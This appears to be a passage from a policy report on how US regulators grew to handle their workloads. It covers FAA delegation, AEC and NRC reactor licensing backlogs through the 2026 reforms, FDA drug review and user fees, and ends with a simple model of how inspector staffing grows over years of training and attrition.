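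Congress also kept delegation, with tighter limits. A December 2020 law gave the FAA a say in which company employees could act on its behalf and restricted delegation for critical new design features. The panel's finding seems the most useful one for anyone planning a regulator. Delegation can help inspectors who know what to check cover more work, but a regulator that does not understand a new system cannot tell which parts are safe to delegate.

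### The five dates

| Date | Aviation inspection | Time since mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Late 1925, the Morrow board's report | – |
| Mandate | 20 May 1926, the Air Commerce Act | – |
| First operation | 7 December 1926, the first airworthiness inspection | under 7 months |
| Working scale | About mid-1929, for approving aircraft designs | about 3 years |
| First correction | 23 June 1938, the Civil Aeronautics Act | 12 years |

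The date for working scale is a judgement based on the number of type certificates issued. The Branch issued 123 in fiscal 1929, up from 38 the year before, but these figures do not show how long applicants waited. The date applies only to aircraft designs, because federal licensing did not cover every pilot until 1941.

The United States did not have a single authority over its airspace until 1958, 32 years after the Air Commerce Act. Approving a biplane required a few engineers and a manufacturer who wanted the certificate, but for one agency to control the airspace, the Civil Aeronautics Board had to give up powers and the armed forces had to give up authority over flights. Hiring more people early at the Aeronautics Branch would not have settled who held those powers.

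## How reactor licensing fell behind its applications in the United States

The Air Commerce Act had given one department the job of both promoting aviation and making it safe. Congress repeated this arrangement for nuclear power in 1954, and by the late 1960s the industry had grown beyond its regulator's capacity.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made nuclear technology a virtual government monopoly under the five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build and run reactors. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, attribute this change mostly to the Cold War. American officials feared that countries short of energy would turn to the Soviet Union if it developed civilian reactors first. The 1954 act left the AEC responsible for making weapons, encouraging commercial nuclear power and protecting the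 public from its hazards. Walker and Wellock, who wrote as the regulator's own historians, conclude that these jobs proved incompatible within one agency.

Regulation was a tiny part of the Atomic Energy Commission's work. In fiscal 1971 the agency spent about $14 million on regulation, or 0.6% of the roughly $2.3 billion it received, according to GAO figures. Many officials worried more about too many rules than too few. Commissioner Willard Libby warned in 1955 that "unnecessary regulation" could stop nuclear power before it got started.

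### Two licences for one plant

A company needed a construction permit before it could build a reactor and an operating licence before it could load the fuel. For the permit, the AEC wanted "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run at the proposed site without undue risk, but it did not ask for final technical data. Construction could therefore start while safety questions were still open, and the AEC could demand changes later. But by the time the AEC considered the operating licence, the company had already paid for most of the plant.

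By 1971 an application for a construction permit went through five steps:

1. The company submitted four to six volumes of technical information, including an analysis of possible accidents and the equipment that would prevent or limit them.
2. An AEC project leader divided the review among staff specialists and consultants, who sent the company several rounds of written questions.
3. The staff sent their evaluation to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of up to 15 outside experts. The committee had been studying the application at the same time and gave the commissioners its own opinion.
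4. The staff published a safety evaluation that took account of the committee's advice.
5. A board of two technical experts and a lawyer held a public hearing before the decision.

In the 1950s the reviewers had very little operating experience to draw on. They were unsure how radiation would affect reactor materials, how long metals would last under stress, and how water would react with uranium and other elements in a reactor. Companies also proposed such different designs that the AEC could not write universal standards. The chairman of the advisory committee told Congress in 1956 that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment".

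That year the AEC overrode the committee's judgement. In January the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison, applied to build a fast breeder reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. A breeder produces more fuel than it consumes, and this one was far more complex than the water-cooled reactors in earlier applications. The committee reported privately that there was too little information to be confident the reactor would be safe at that site. In June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, accidentally told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking, although the AEC was still reviewing the application.

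The commissioners approved the permit on 2 August by three votes to one, and added the word "conditional". The permit allowed the company to build the reactor but not operate it. The U.S. Supreme Court later considered this distinction in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). The AEC also refused to show the committee's report to the governor of Michigan.

Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC, asked its staff whether a separate agency should regulate reactors. The staff advised against it, mainly because a purely regulatory body would struggle to recruit qualified people. Congress settled for smaller reforms in the Price-Anderson Act of August 1957, which gave the advisory committee a basis in law, made its reports on licensing cases public and required a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked these changes but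 accepted them because the same Act provided the accident insurance that reactor owners wanted.

### The orders arrive

By 1962 the country had only 14 power reactors in operation or under construction. The next year General Electric offered to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed price of $66 million. It expected to lose money on the contract and hoped to create a market. Westinghouse responded with similar offers, and sales took off:

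| Year | Reactors sold | Share of the generating capacity utilities bought |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 4 | 17% |
| 1966 | 20 | 36% |
| 1967 | 31 | 49% |
| 1968 | 17 | 47% |

Reactors were also getting bigger much faster than anyone could learn from running them. Designs grew to 1,000 megawatts while operating experience came from units of about 200 megawatts or less. By the time the 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant began operating in 1969, the AEC had issued construction permits for 38 larger plants.

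Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50% while its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600%, according to Walker and Wellock. The average time to process a construction permit rose from about one year to more than 18 months. GAO audited the process in 1971 at the Joint Committee's request, but timed only the technical review. It found that the staff took 7 months to report to the advisory committee in fiscal 1967 and 14 months in fiscal 1971.

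GAO's staffing figures look better because they count only professional staff and start from 1967. By that count, the regulatory staff grew by 92%, and the two divisions that did most of the reviewing grew by 171%. But applications had jumped in fiscal 1966, a year before the staff began to grow significantly. In June 1971 the AEC had 48 applications under review. It had issued 11 permits and licences for commercial plants in the previous twelve months, and at that rate the backlog would take more than four years to clear.

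If the caseload grew sevenfold while the staff grew by half, each employee had almost five times as much work, yet a permit took only about one and a half times as long. This comparison is rough because the caseload figure includes inspections, but the difference may be partly because reviews became less thorough. The head of the group that reviewed sites and radiation told GAO that his staff were not examining some areas as thoroughly as he thought desirable. Two of the four project leaders GAO asked said that applicants' construction schedules had sometimes influenced the depth of their reviews. The AEC replied that its reviews had been fully adequate for the requirements in force at the time.

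### Why hiring did not clear the queue

Much of the delay came from incomplete applications. The AEC took about five and a half months to send a company its first set of questions, which could number up to 177. Staff estimated that 50% to 80% of these were requests for information missing from the application. In the four cases GAO studied closely, companies took about three months to answer, so the AEC might not have a complete application until eight months after it began work.

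Better instructions to applicants would have helped. In 1968 an AEC official compiled a list of the questions reviewers had been asking, but the agency never sent it to applicants, and reviewers were still asking some of the same questions in 1970 and 1971. The AEC had set up a Division of Reactor Standards in February 1967 to write the missing criteria, but managers gave individual cases priority, and in fiscal 1971 the division spent only 20% of its professional time on standards. By November 1971 the AEC had issued 18 safety guides, and the division official in charge of them thought the agency needed 66 more.

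The reviewers also lacked a manual. An assistant director was working alone on a standard review plan and had made very little progress in eight months because of his other duties. New staff learned informally from senior colleagues. The AEC spent about $1.1 million on a computer system to help with reviews before abandoning it in June 1971. Officials said nobody had used its data to evaluate an application.

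The AEC had some excuse, since reactor designs were not standardised and applicants often ignored existing guidance. But reviews would not get faster as long as reviewers spent all their time on pending applications rather than standards. The agency agreed with GAO's recommendations and said it would assign full-time staff to standards and accept only reasonably complete applications.

### Emergency cooling and Calvert Cliffs

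Two disputes in 1971 added to the reviewers' work. One was about what happens when a reactor loses its cooling water. The fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so it can melt unless an emergency system replaces the water. Regulators had relied on the containment building around the reactor to hold in the radioactivity if the fuel melted. In 1966 the advisory committee pressed the AEC to look into the problem, and a year later a task force concluded that a meltdown could breach the containment if emergency cooling failed.

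Safety now depended heavily on emergency core cooling systems that nobody had tested properly. The AEC had been planning a test reactor since the early 1960s, but the project kept falling behind schedule, and the agency diverted some of the project's money to breeder reactors. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests with an electrically heated core 9 inches long, compared with 12 feet in a power reactor. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90% of it flowed out through the same break that had caused the loss of coolant. The tests cast doubt on the methods the AEC used to predict such accidents, but they did not show that real systems would fail, because the model differed from a real reactor in many ways.

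The AEC tried to keep the results quiet and withheld them even from the Joint Committee. In June 1971 it published interim criteria that in effect limited how much heat a reactor could generate. Outside critics attacked the criteria and some scientists at the AEC's own laboratories had doubts, so the agency held a single hearing for all plants to avoid arguing the issue in every case. The hearing began in early 1972 and took 135 days spread over a year and a half. The final rule made small but important changes to the interim criteria. One hearing was probably quicker than dozens, but it put disagreements among the AEC's own experts on the front pages of newspapers.

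The other dispute was about the environment. From January 1970 the National Environmental Policy Act required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their actions. The AEC feared that full reviews would overwhelm its staff, so it decided to rely on other agencies' assessments and to consider environmental issues at hearings only when someone raised them. Environmentalists sued the AEC over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. On 23 July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency's "crabbed interpretation" made "a mockery of the Act". The AEC now had to investigate every environmental question itself, even when a plant met other agencies' standards.

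The AEC's industry report for 1971, quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 3*, attributed the longer reviews to the surge in orders, new environmental laws, and more and longer hearings. The Congressional Budget Office later estimated that each extra month of licensing added $8.9 million to the cost of a reactor. But *Uranium Triangle* (2022), a study of licensing in the 1970s, notes that researchers still disagree about how much of the rise in construction costs came from changes in licensing.

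### Separating the promoter from the regulator

By the early 1970s critics were saying that the AEC could not be trusted to regulate reactors while it was also developing them. Many in the industry also wanted change because they blamed the agency for delays. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, President Richard Nixon asked Congress for a new agency that could concentrate on licensing nuclear plants and presumably do it faster. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 gave reactor development to one new agency and regulation to another, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

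The NRC opened in January 1975 and took over the licensing and rule-making that the AEC's regulatory staff had done for two decades. It inherited their rules, including the new requirements for emergency cooling, along with the unresolved safety questions and the public's distrust. The main change was that officials responsible for promoting reactors could no longer overrule the regulators on safety.

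### What Three Mile Island exposed

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The instruments did not show the operators clearly what was happening. The emergency cooling system started as designed, but the operators reduced its flow to a trickle, and about half the core melted. The containment held, and very little radioactivity escaped.

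The AEC and the NRC had assumed that such an accident would most likely start with a break in a large pipe. This one started with a minor mechanical fault, which the operators' mistakes made far worse. Similar malfunctions had already occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together and passed on the warning.

The NRC's reforms dealt with these gaps, as Walker and Wellock describe:

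- *Inspection.* The NRC expanded its programme of resident inspectors to station at least two at every plant site.
- *Operator training.* It tightened the training, testing and licensing of operators and encouraged the use of simulators.
- *Operating data.* A new office began to review reports from working plants systematically.

The NRC also required utilities to plan for evacuating the area within 10 miles of each plant. It could not force states to cooperate, and New York and Massachusetts refused, hoping to stop two plants. The NRC suspended new operating licences after the accident and did not issue another full-power licence until August 1980. It licensed more than 40 other reactors over the next nine years, most of which had received construction permits in the mid-1970s. As of 1986, no utility had ordered a plant since 1978, so new applications stopped before the NRC had shown that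 it could keep up with them.

### Deadlines and staffing since 2024

In 2007 the NRC expected at least 20 applications for 29 reactors, and it grew to about 4,000 staff by 2010 to prepare for them, according to Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), a commentary that defends the agency's recent reforms. The agency took nearly four years to license two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, and most of the other applications never led to a reactor.

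Congress tried to prepare the NRC for another wave of applications with the ADVANCE Act of July 2024, which gave it new powers to hire directly, pay more and award bonuses. GAO's *Nuclear Power* reported in September 2026 that the NRC had paid $335,000 in performance bonuses to 18 people but had not used its new powers to hire directly or pay more. Keith (2026), in *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures*, reports that the House passed a bill in November that would give the NRC still more authority over pay.

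President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 required the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and on licence renewals within 12, and to enforce these deadlines by capping the fees it can recover (POWER, *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify*, 2026). A construction permit took roughly 18 months in 1970, when utilities were complaining bitterly about delays.

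The order also demanded a complete revision of the NRC's regulations, with proposals in 9 months and final rules in 18, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*. The broad overhaul of reactor licensing was still only a proposal in September 2026, as reported in Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*, but three narrower rules were further along:

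- *Hearings.* Contested hearings will start as soon as practicable after the NRC admits an issue for argument, instead of waiting for the technical review to end, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). The rule covers proceedings announced from 3 December 2026, as National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) notes.
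- *Existing data.* Applicants can reuse test results from reactors that the energy and defence departments have authorised. Some commenters feared that this would weaken independent review, and the NRC replied that its safety requirements had not changed, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.
- *The advisory committee.* From February 2027, unless the NRC receives significant objections, the committee will do only the reviews that the law requires, plus any the commissioners request. It will also lose its power to recommend new rules and get a reply within 90 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026).

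The change to hearings saves time by running two stages at the same time, which need not make either less thorough. Narrowing the committee's role is riskier, because this committee pushed the AEC to investigate meltdowns in 1966.

The NRC is shrinking while all this happens. Its headcount fell from 2,957 in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026, and GAO found that most of the loss came from voluntary retirements. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May 2026 that 510 people had left in 16 months and only 59 had joined. FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* quotes him as saying that the agency was losing its most experienced staff and would replace them with "interns and fellows". The White House had proposed cutting another 196 posts.

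So far the staff losses have not obviously slowed licensing. In September 2026 the NRC approved construction of the first BWRX-300, a small reactor, after a 14-month review, four months ahead of schedule. Freedom Bunker also reports that most of the officials and outside experts GAO interviewed were not worried about safety or timeliness. But one permit is little evidence of how the agency would cope with many applications at once, and GAO considered it too soon to judge whether the new methods make up for the lost staff.

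### The five dates

| Date | Reactor licensing | Time since mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 1953, fear of losing a "nuclear power race" | – |
| Mandate | 1954, the Atomic Energy Act | – |
| First operation | By August 1956, a construction permit | about 2 years |
| Working scale | By 1965, for a handful of applications a year; lost by 1970 | about 11 years |
| First correction | August 1957, the Price-Anderson Act | 3 years |

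The 1965 date is based on permits taking about a year when the AEC received four or five applications annually. The first correction came early because the Detroit breeder reactor exposed the AEC's conflict of interest almost immediately, but the agency kept its double mandate until January 1975.

It is hard to say whether the NRC is at working scale now, because that depends on how many applications for advanced reactors arrive. The agency has been developing a tool to estimate the staff it will need. GAO found that the NRC had postponed the tool several times and planned to finish it by the end of 2026.

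## How drug review gained staff and speed in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also fell behind on reviewing applications, for much longer than the reactor regulators did. Congress first made its job much harder, but the agency later caught up, largely because it could hire more reviewers.

### From a right to object to a duty to approve

Under the 1938 drug law, a company had to send the FDA safety data before selling a new drug, but it did not need the agency's approval. The company could start selling if the FDA did not object within the deadline, normally 60 days and at most 180. In practice, the agency could extend the deadline by asking for more information, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Drug Regulation Act*.

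The Merrell company wanted to sell thalidomide in the United States. The law would have let the drug through if Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had done nothing, but she distrusted its safety data and kept asking for more. By late 1961 it was clear that thalidomide caused severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application, according to Global Health NOW.

As in 1938, a reform bill already existed. Senator Estes Kefauver's subcommittee began investigating the drug industry in December 1959, and he introduced his bill in April 1961, according to the legislative history in a court ruling published by Justia. His hearings were largely about high prices for drugs of doubtful value. The Heritage Foundation, a critic of the law, thought it would not have passed without thalidomide.

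The amendments of October 1962 changed drug review considerably:

- *Approval.* A company could not sell a new drug until the FDA approved it. The agency had 180 days to approve an application or offer a hearing on its faults, unless both sides agreed to take longer.
- *Effectiveness.* The company had to provide "substantial evidence" that the drug did what the label claimed. The law defined this as adequate and well-controlled studies by qualified experts.
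- *Human trials.* Companies had to notify the FDA before testing a drug on people. Merrell had been able to distribute thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors for trials without doing so.

Reviewers now had to judge whether a drug was effective, which was new to them and required assessing whether clinical trials were sound. In an FDA article, agency official Robert Temple says that before 1962 the FDA had little good evidence of a drug's benefits to weigh against its risks. By 1980 a review team consisted of a physician for the clinical results, a pharmacologist for the animal tests and a chemist for the manufacturing, often with help from a statistician or a microbiologist.

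### Reviewing the drugs already on sale

The effectiveness rule also applied to drugs that the FDA had cleared only for safety since 1938, so the agency had to judge thousands of old products while new applications kept arriving. Congress gave companies two years to prepare, until October 1964. That year the FDA told them to report on their drugs, but they did not comply, and their trade association challenged the order in court.

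James Goddard, who became FDA commissioner in 1966, asked the National Academy of Sciences for help. According to the National Academies' *The Drug Efficacy Study 1966-1969* (2013), the Academy recruited 180 specialists and divided them into 30 panels, each covering a type of drug. The panels used evidence from the companies, the FDA's files and the medical literature. They judged each claim for a drug separately, which required tens of thousands of decisions.

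The panels sent in their first reports in October 1967 and their last in April 1969. They submitted 2,824 reports, covering about 3,700 drugs from 237 companies, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *American Public Health Association v. Veneman* (1972). The outside experts took about three years to finish a scientific review that the FDA had barely started in the previous four.

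But the panels could only give advice. The FDA evaluated each report again, published its own conclusion and gave the company time to find better evidence: up to 12 months if the drug was "probably effective", 6 months if it was "possibly effective" and 30 days if substantial evidence was lacking. The company could keep selling the drug in the meantime, and it could ask for a hearing before the FDA withdrew approval.

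The FDA fell behind in evaluating the reports. In September 1970 the commissioner expected to publish all of them by July 1971. In February 1972 the FDA still had 814 to evaluate, including 327 it had sent back to the Academy for a second look. The American Public Health Association sued, and in August 1972 the court ruled in its favour. The FDA had left some drugs on the market even after their makers missed the deadline for requesting a hearing. The judge decided to set a deadline for the rest of the work.

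By 1984 the FDA had found 2,225 of the products effective and 1,051 ineffective, with 167 still pending. According to the FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*, the agency made a final decision on a group of hormone combinations as recently as May 2026, and a few proceedings remain open, including one on amphetamines. Drugs in open proceedings can stay on sale.

Once the panels had solved the shortage of experts, the speed of the review depended on the FDA's own evaluations and the legal procedure, so recruiting twice as many specialists would have saved little time. The FDA also needed staff to turn the panels' advice into decisions that would survive a legal challenge.

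### The "drug lag"

In the 1970s critics complained of a "drug lag", meaning that Americans got new medicines later than patients abroad. GAO's *FDA Drug Approval* (1980) found that 13 of the 14 important drugs it examined had been available in at least one foreign country first. Propranolol, a major advance in treating high blood pressure, reached British patients more than seven years before Americans. However, some of the 14 reached the United States before some of the other countries.

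GAO also followed the 132 applications that companies submitted in 1975. By the end of May 1979, the FDA had approved 69 of them, only one within the six months that the law allowed. Approval took an average of 20 months, about three of which were due to the companies. This average was probably too low, because it left out every application still waiting. GAO reported in testimony that the FDA's own figure was about 34 months for the 80 applications it approved in fiscal 1978, some of which had been submitted several years earlier.

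Reviews of 20 or even 34 months cannot alone explain a seven-year lag. Some of the lag must have come from exceptionally slow reviews, or from companies taking longer to test a drug and apply in the United States. GAO noted that the FDA had no clear policy on accepting foreign trials.

Many of the causes of slow drug review resembled problems at the Atomic Energy Commission. The FDA's guidelines were vague, companies sent incomplete applications, and reviewers were slow to tell them what was missing. Reviewers also spent limited time on reviewing, and their workload was uneven. The agency aimed to cut processing times by 25% for important drugs and 15% for others. GAO's *Results Encouraging but Progress Slow* found in 1981 that the FDA was processing recent applications for important drugs 36% faster than those from 1976 and 1977.

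The improvement either did not last or did not reach most drugs. Applications submitted in 1987 took an average of 33 months to be approved, according to GAO's *FDA Drug Approval* (1995). The average then fell steadily, to 19 months for those submitted in 1992. Most of this decline happened before the FDA had any money from fees, although fees may have sped up the last of these applications.

### What the fees bought

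Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in October 1992. Under it, companies paid a fee for most applications and annual fees for each factory and for each drug without a generic competitor. By 2001 the application fee was $309,647, according to the Cato Institute.

The FDA could spend the fees only on reviewing drugs and biologics, which are medicines such as vaccines that come from living organisms. To collect the fees, it also had to keep spending at least as much public money on these reviews as it had in 1992, adjusted for inflation, so the fees could not replace that money.

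In return, the FDA agreed to performance goals. By the end of fiscal 1997, it was to review priority drugs, those that promised a significant advance over existing treatments, within 6 months and standard drugs within 12. The 1997 renewal of the law cut the goal for standard drugs to 10 months. A review counted as complete if the FDA either approved the drug or sent a letter listing its problems.

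The FDA hired nearly 600 reviewers under the first five-year programme. Over a longer period, the staff working on drug and biologic reviews grew from 1,277 in fiscal 1992 to 2,346 in fiscal 2000, measured in full-time posts, according to GAO's *Food And Drug Administration* (2002). Fees brought in $9 million of the money spent on reviews in 1993 and $161 million in 2001, by which time they paid for half the work. Median approval times fell sharply at first and then levelled off:

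| Year of approval | Standard drugs (months) | Priority drugs (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 27 | 21 |
| 1995 | 18 | 5 |
| 1997 | 15 | 6 |
| 1999 | 14 | 6 |
| 2001 | 14 | 6 |

The size of the improvement depends on how one counts. Relias Media's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act up for reauthorization* reports that the FDA told Congress the median time for standard drugs, counted by fiscal year, fell from 22 months in 1993 to 12 in 1999.

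A study involving researchers at the University of Michigan attributed faster reviews to extra staff rather than to the fee law itself. Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA "has no impact on approval times"* (2003) reports that staffing had been growing rapidly for about five years before the law took effect because of a larger federal budget. The researchers estimated that every 100 additional staff shortened the average review by 3.3 months.

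This estimate cannot hold indefinitely. At that rate, the 1,069 posts the FDA added between 1992 and 2000 would have cut reviews by 35 months, which is longer than the median review took in 1993. But the main finding is plausible, because approval times were falling well before the fees began. Congress could probably have bought much of the same speed with ordinary appropriations if it had been willing to keep paying.

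Drug review gained more than 1,000 posts while other FDA programmes, such as food safety and medical devices, lost almost 1,200, so the agency's total staff hardly changed. It had to keep up its spending on reviews and also find about $250 million for pay rises that Congress had not funded. The FDA cut back on inspections of device manufacturers and stopped routinely inspecting those that made lower-risk products.

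The 1997 renewal also added to reviewers' work by requiring them to meet companies while drugs were still in development. Reviewers estimated that a full meeting took between 125 and 545 hours of staff time. Reviewers of biologics spent about 12 days a year on training and professional development, while the FDA recommended 20.

### Whether deadlines distort judgement

A reviewer who is running out of time can approve a doubtful drug or send the company a list of problems. Sending the list protects patients, but it can also make the agency look faster than it is, because it meets the review deadline without an approval. In 2001, only 37% of approved standard applications passed on the first round of review, down from 54% in 1998. Over the same period, the median approval time for standard drugs with entirely new active ingredients rose from about 13 months to 20, even though the FDA was meeting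 its goals.

Critics were more worried about bad approvals. Lurie (2002), in *GAO Report Backs Link Between Drug User Fees and Higher Rate of Drug Withdrawals*, cited a 1998 survey by the consumer group Public Citizen, where he worked. FDA physicians told the group they had opposed 27 drugs that the agency approved in the previous three years. This disagreement does not prove that the reviewers were right, and the survey alone cannot show that deadlines caused the approvals.

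The withdrawal figures are also weak evidence. GAO found that the FDA approved 193 new drugs in the eight years before the fee law, and that companies later withdrew 6 of them for safety reasons. They withdrew 9 of the 259 approved in the next eight years, which raised the rate from 3.1% to 3.5%. One fewer withdrawal would have erased the increase. The rate was 5.3% for drugs approved between 1997 and 2000, but the FDA objected that such short periods contain too few withdrawals for a comparison. However, problems with the newest drugs had also had the least time to emerge.

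Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, used a better comparison. They found that after the fee law, approvals bunched in the weeks before the deadlines. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at any other time:

| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
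| New "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a label | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Company stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The intervals are very wide because so few drugs had these problems. FDA staff replied in a letter to the journal that the data contained errors and that they found no significant association using the agency's own records. Carpenter and his colleagues reran the analysis with corrections and stood by their main conclusion.

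The comparison group included drugs approved after their deadlines, and these should have included many of the hardest cases. That weakens the alternative explanation that difficult drugs both take up all the available time and are more dangerous.

Later evidence supports a milder version of the finding. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed 222 drugs and biologics that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Those approved close to a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety problems (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.1). Reviews shorter than 200 days were associated with fewer problems, so speed alone does not seem to be the cause. More likely, a deadline can force the FDA to decide on a drug while questions about it remain open, though none of these studies can prove this.

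Whether industry money biases reviewers is harder to measure. Companies do not pay per approval, so approving a drug earns the FDA nothing extra. Pressure is more likely to come from renewing the law, which expires every five years. The FDA negotiates its goals with the companies that pay the fees, and without that money it would have to lay off reviewers. For years the FDA could not spend the fees on monitoring drugs after approval, even though faster approvals made that work more important. The 2002 renewal changed this, and the FDA planned to spend about $71 million over five years and add 100 staff for drug safety.

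### The five dates

| Date | Premarket drug review | Time since mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Autumn 1937, the elixir deaths | – |
| Mandate | June 1938, the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | – |
| First operation | 1938, the first drugs cleared for safety | under 7 months |
| First correction | October 1962, the drug amendments | 24 years |
| Working scale | About 1997, for reviewing safety and effectiveness | 59 years |

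The last date is based on the fall in approval times and on the FDA's *FY 2002 Performance Report to Congress*, which states that the agency consistently met its goals under the fee law. Counting all 59 years as one delay would be unfair, because the FDA's job changed in 1962. The agency took about 35 years from then, and it was still working through the old drugs in 1997.

Fees shortened the wait for a reviewer because they paid for recruitment year after year. New reviewers still needed time to gain experience, and GAO warned in 1995 that the full effect would take several years to appear. Fees could also do little about the time companies took during the review, which was about a fifth of the total, or about the years of laboratory work and clinical trials before it. Development and review together took more than a decade on average, so saving 13 months on a standard drug was useful but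 shortened patients' overall wait only modestly.

A regulator also needs a steady supply of paying applicants before it can rely on fees. Between fiscal 1998 and 2002, companies submitted fewer applications than the FDA had forecast, and more of them qualified for fee exemptions. The agency collected about $57 million less than it expected and had to spend savings from earlier years to keep its reviewers.

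## Recruiting and training technical inspectors

User fees let the FDA hire hundreds of drug reviewers, but they still had to learn the job. Inspectors can take even longer to train because they often work alone on somebody else's premises, where no senior colleague can catch their mistakes. An inspector's *time to qualify* is the period from hiring until they may work unsupervised. More funding attracts more recruits but does much less to shorten this period.

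### From vacancy to working alone

Air traffic controllers direct aircraft rather than inspect them, but they go through much the same stages as inspectors, and the records of their progress are unusually good. GAO's *Air Traffic Control Workforce* (2025) followed people from their application to the FAA through to certification:

- *Vacancy to offer.* Each announcement for beginners draws about 18,500 applications. Between fiscal 2017 and 2022, 62% of the applicants whom the FAA invited to take its aptitude test never took it.
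- *Clearance.* Candidates need medical and security approval. In recent years, those who needed a further psychological evaluation have waited more than two years on average.
- *Classroom training.* Beginners spend four to six months at the FAA's academy.
- *Supervised work.* Trainees practise on simulators at the facility where they will work, then direct real traffic under an experienced controller.
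- *Authority to act alone.* The FAA certifies trainees for one position at a time, so they can do part of the job alone before they have finished training.

The whole process takes two to six years, of which the academy accounts for at most half a year. Only about 4% of applicants reached the academy. The wait before the academy is an old problem. GAO's *FAA Staffing*, an audit of the FAA's progress towards its 1988 hiring goals, reported an average wait of 11.5 months.

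Spending more can shorten some of this waiting. The FAA raised the fees it pays for psychological evaluations and added staff to handle them. Between August 2024 and June 2025, the number of candidates waiting for an evaluation fell from about 1,200 to 1,000, even though the total grew from 2,600 to 4,600. The FAA also lets most recruits start training before their background investigation is complete.

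The FAA's safety inspectors, who oversee airlines and other operators, spend a larger share of their training in class. In a 2020 audit, GAO reported that new inspectors received an average of 448 hours of classroom teaching and 168 hours of online courses in their first year, or about 15 working weeks in total. For each task, such as inspecting a cabin, they learned the theory, watched another inspector do it and then did it themselves. They received their credentials only after completing the courses and the practical work.

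The NRC usually adds an oral examination, in which a board checks whether trainees can apply their training to real situations. Inspectors who check how sites account for nuclear material can take more than two years to qualify, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Qualification Programs* (2025). GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) explains that training times at the FDA depend on the work. Drug investigators start by inspecting American factories and need more experience before they can inspect foreign ones alone.

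| Staff | What the time covers | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA safety inspectors | Hiring to working alone | 1 year (goal) | GAO |
| FDA investigators of clinical research | Hiring to inspecting alone | Up to 1 year | GAO |
| FDA drug investigators, American sites | Hiring to inspecting alone | 18 months (goal) | GAO |
| FDA drug investigators, foreign sites | Hiring to inspecting alone | 2 to 3 years | GAO |
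| NRC nuclear material inspectors | Qualification | Can exceed 2 years | NRC Office of the Inspector General |
| FAA air traffic controllers, beginners | Application to full certification | 2 to 6 years | GAO |

Two of these times are goals, so the actual times may be longer. All but the controllers' figure also leave out hiring time, which was six months or longer at the Chemical Safety Board.

An agency can fill every position and still be short of qualified people. The NRC's Inspector General found that 41 of the 148 employees it reviewed in jobs requiring particular qualifications were still in training. The auditors had picked these jobs for their risks, so the share may be lower elsewhere in the agency. The same office reported in 2023 that resident inspectors in one region had been inspecting spent fuel storage without the proper qualifications.

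One way to speed up training is to test what people can do rather than count the courses they have taken. The NRC's programme for resident inspectors has few compulsory courses (NRC, 2025). A mentor watches the trainee carry out each task and decides whether they are ready to do it alone. The NRC expects the basic level to take several months, depending on the trainee's experience, and an apprentice level follows. This approach should save time for people who already know the work, but it depends heavily on the mentors' time and judgement.

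### A model of staff numbers

An institution gains qualified staff when trainees finish and loses them when people resign, retire or change jobs:

next year's qualified staff = this year's × (1 − leaving rate) + trainees who qualify

Take an invented inspectorate that has 20 qualified inspectors and wants 200. Training lasts two years, 50 trainees qualify each year once the first group has finished, and 10% of the qualified staff leave annually. After one year the inspectorate is down to 18 inspectors, because nobody has finished training. After two years it has 18 × 0.9 + 50, or about 66. The last two columns each change one assumption:

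| End of year | Two years' training, 10% leaving | One year's training, 10% leaving | Two years' training, 20% leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 68 | 16 |
| 2 | 66 | 111 | 63 |
| 3 | 110 | 150 | 100 |
| 4 | 149 | 185 | 130 |
| 5 | 184 | **217** | 154 |
| 6 | **215** | 245 | 173 |
| 7 | 244 | 270 | 189 |
| 8 | 269 | 293 | **201** |

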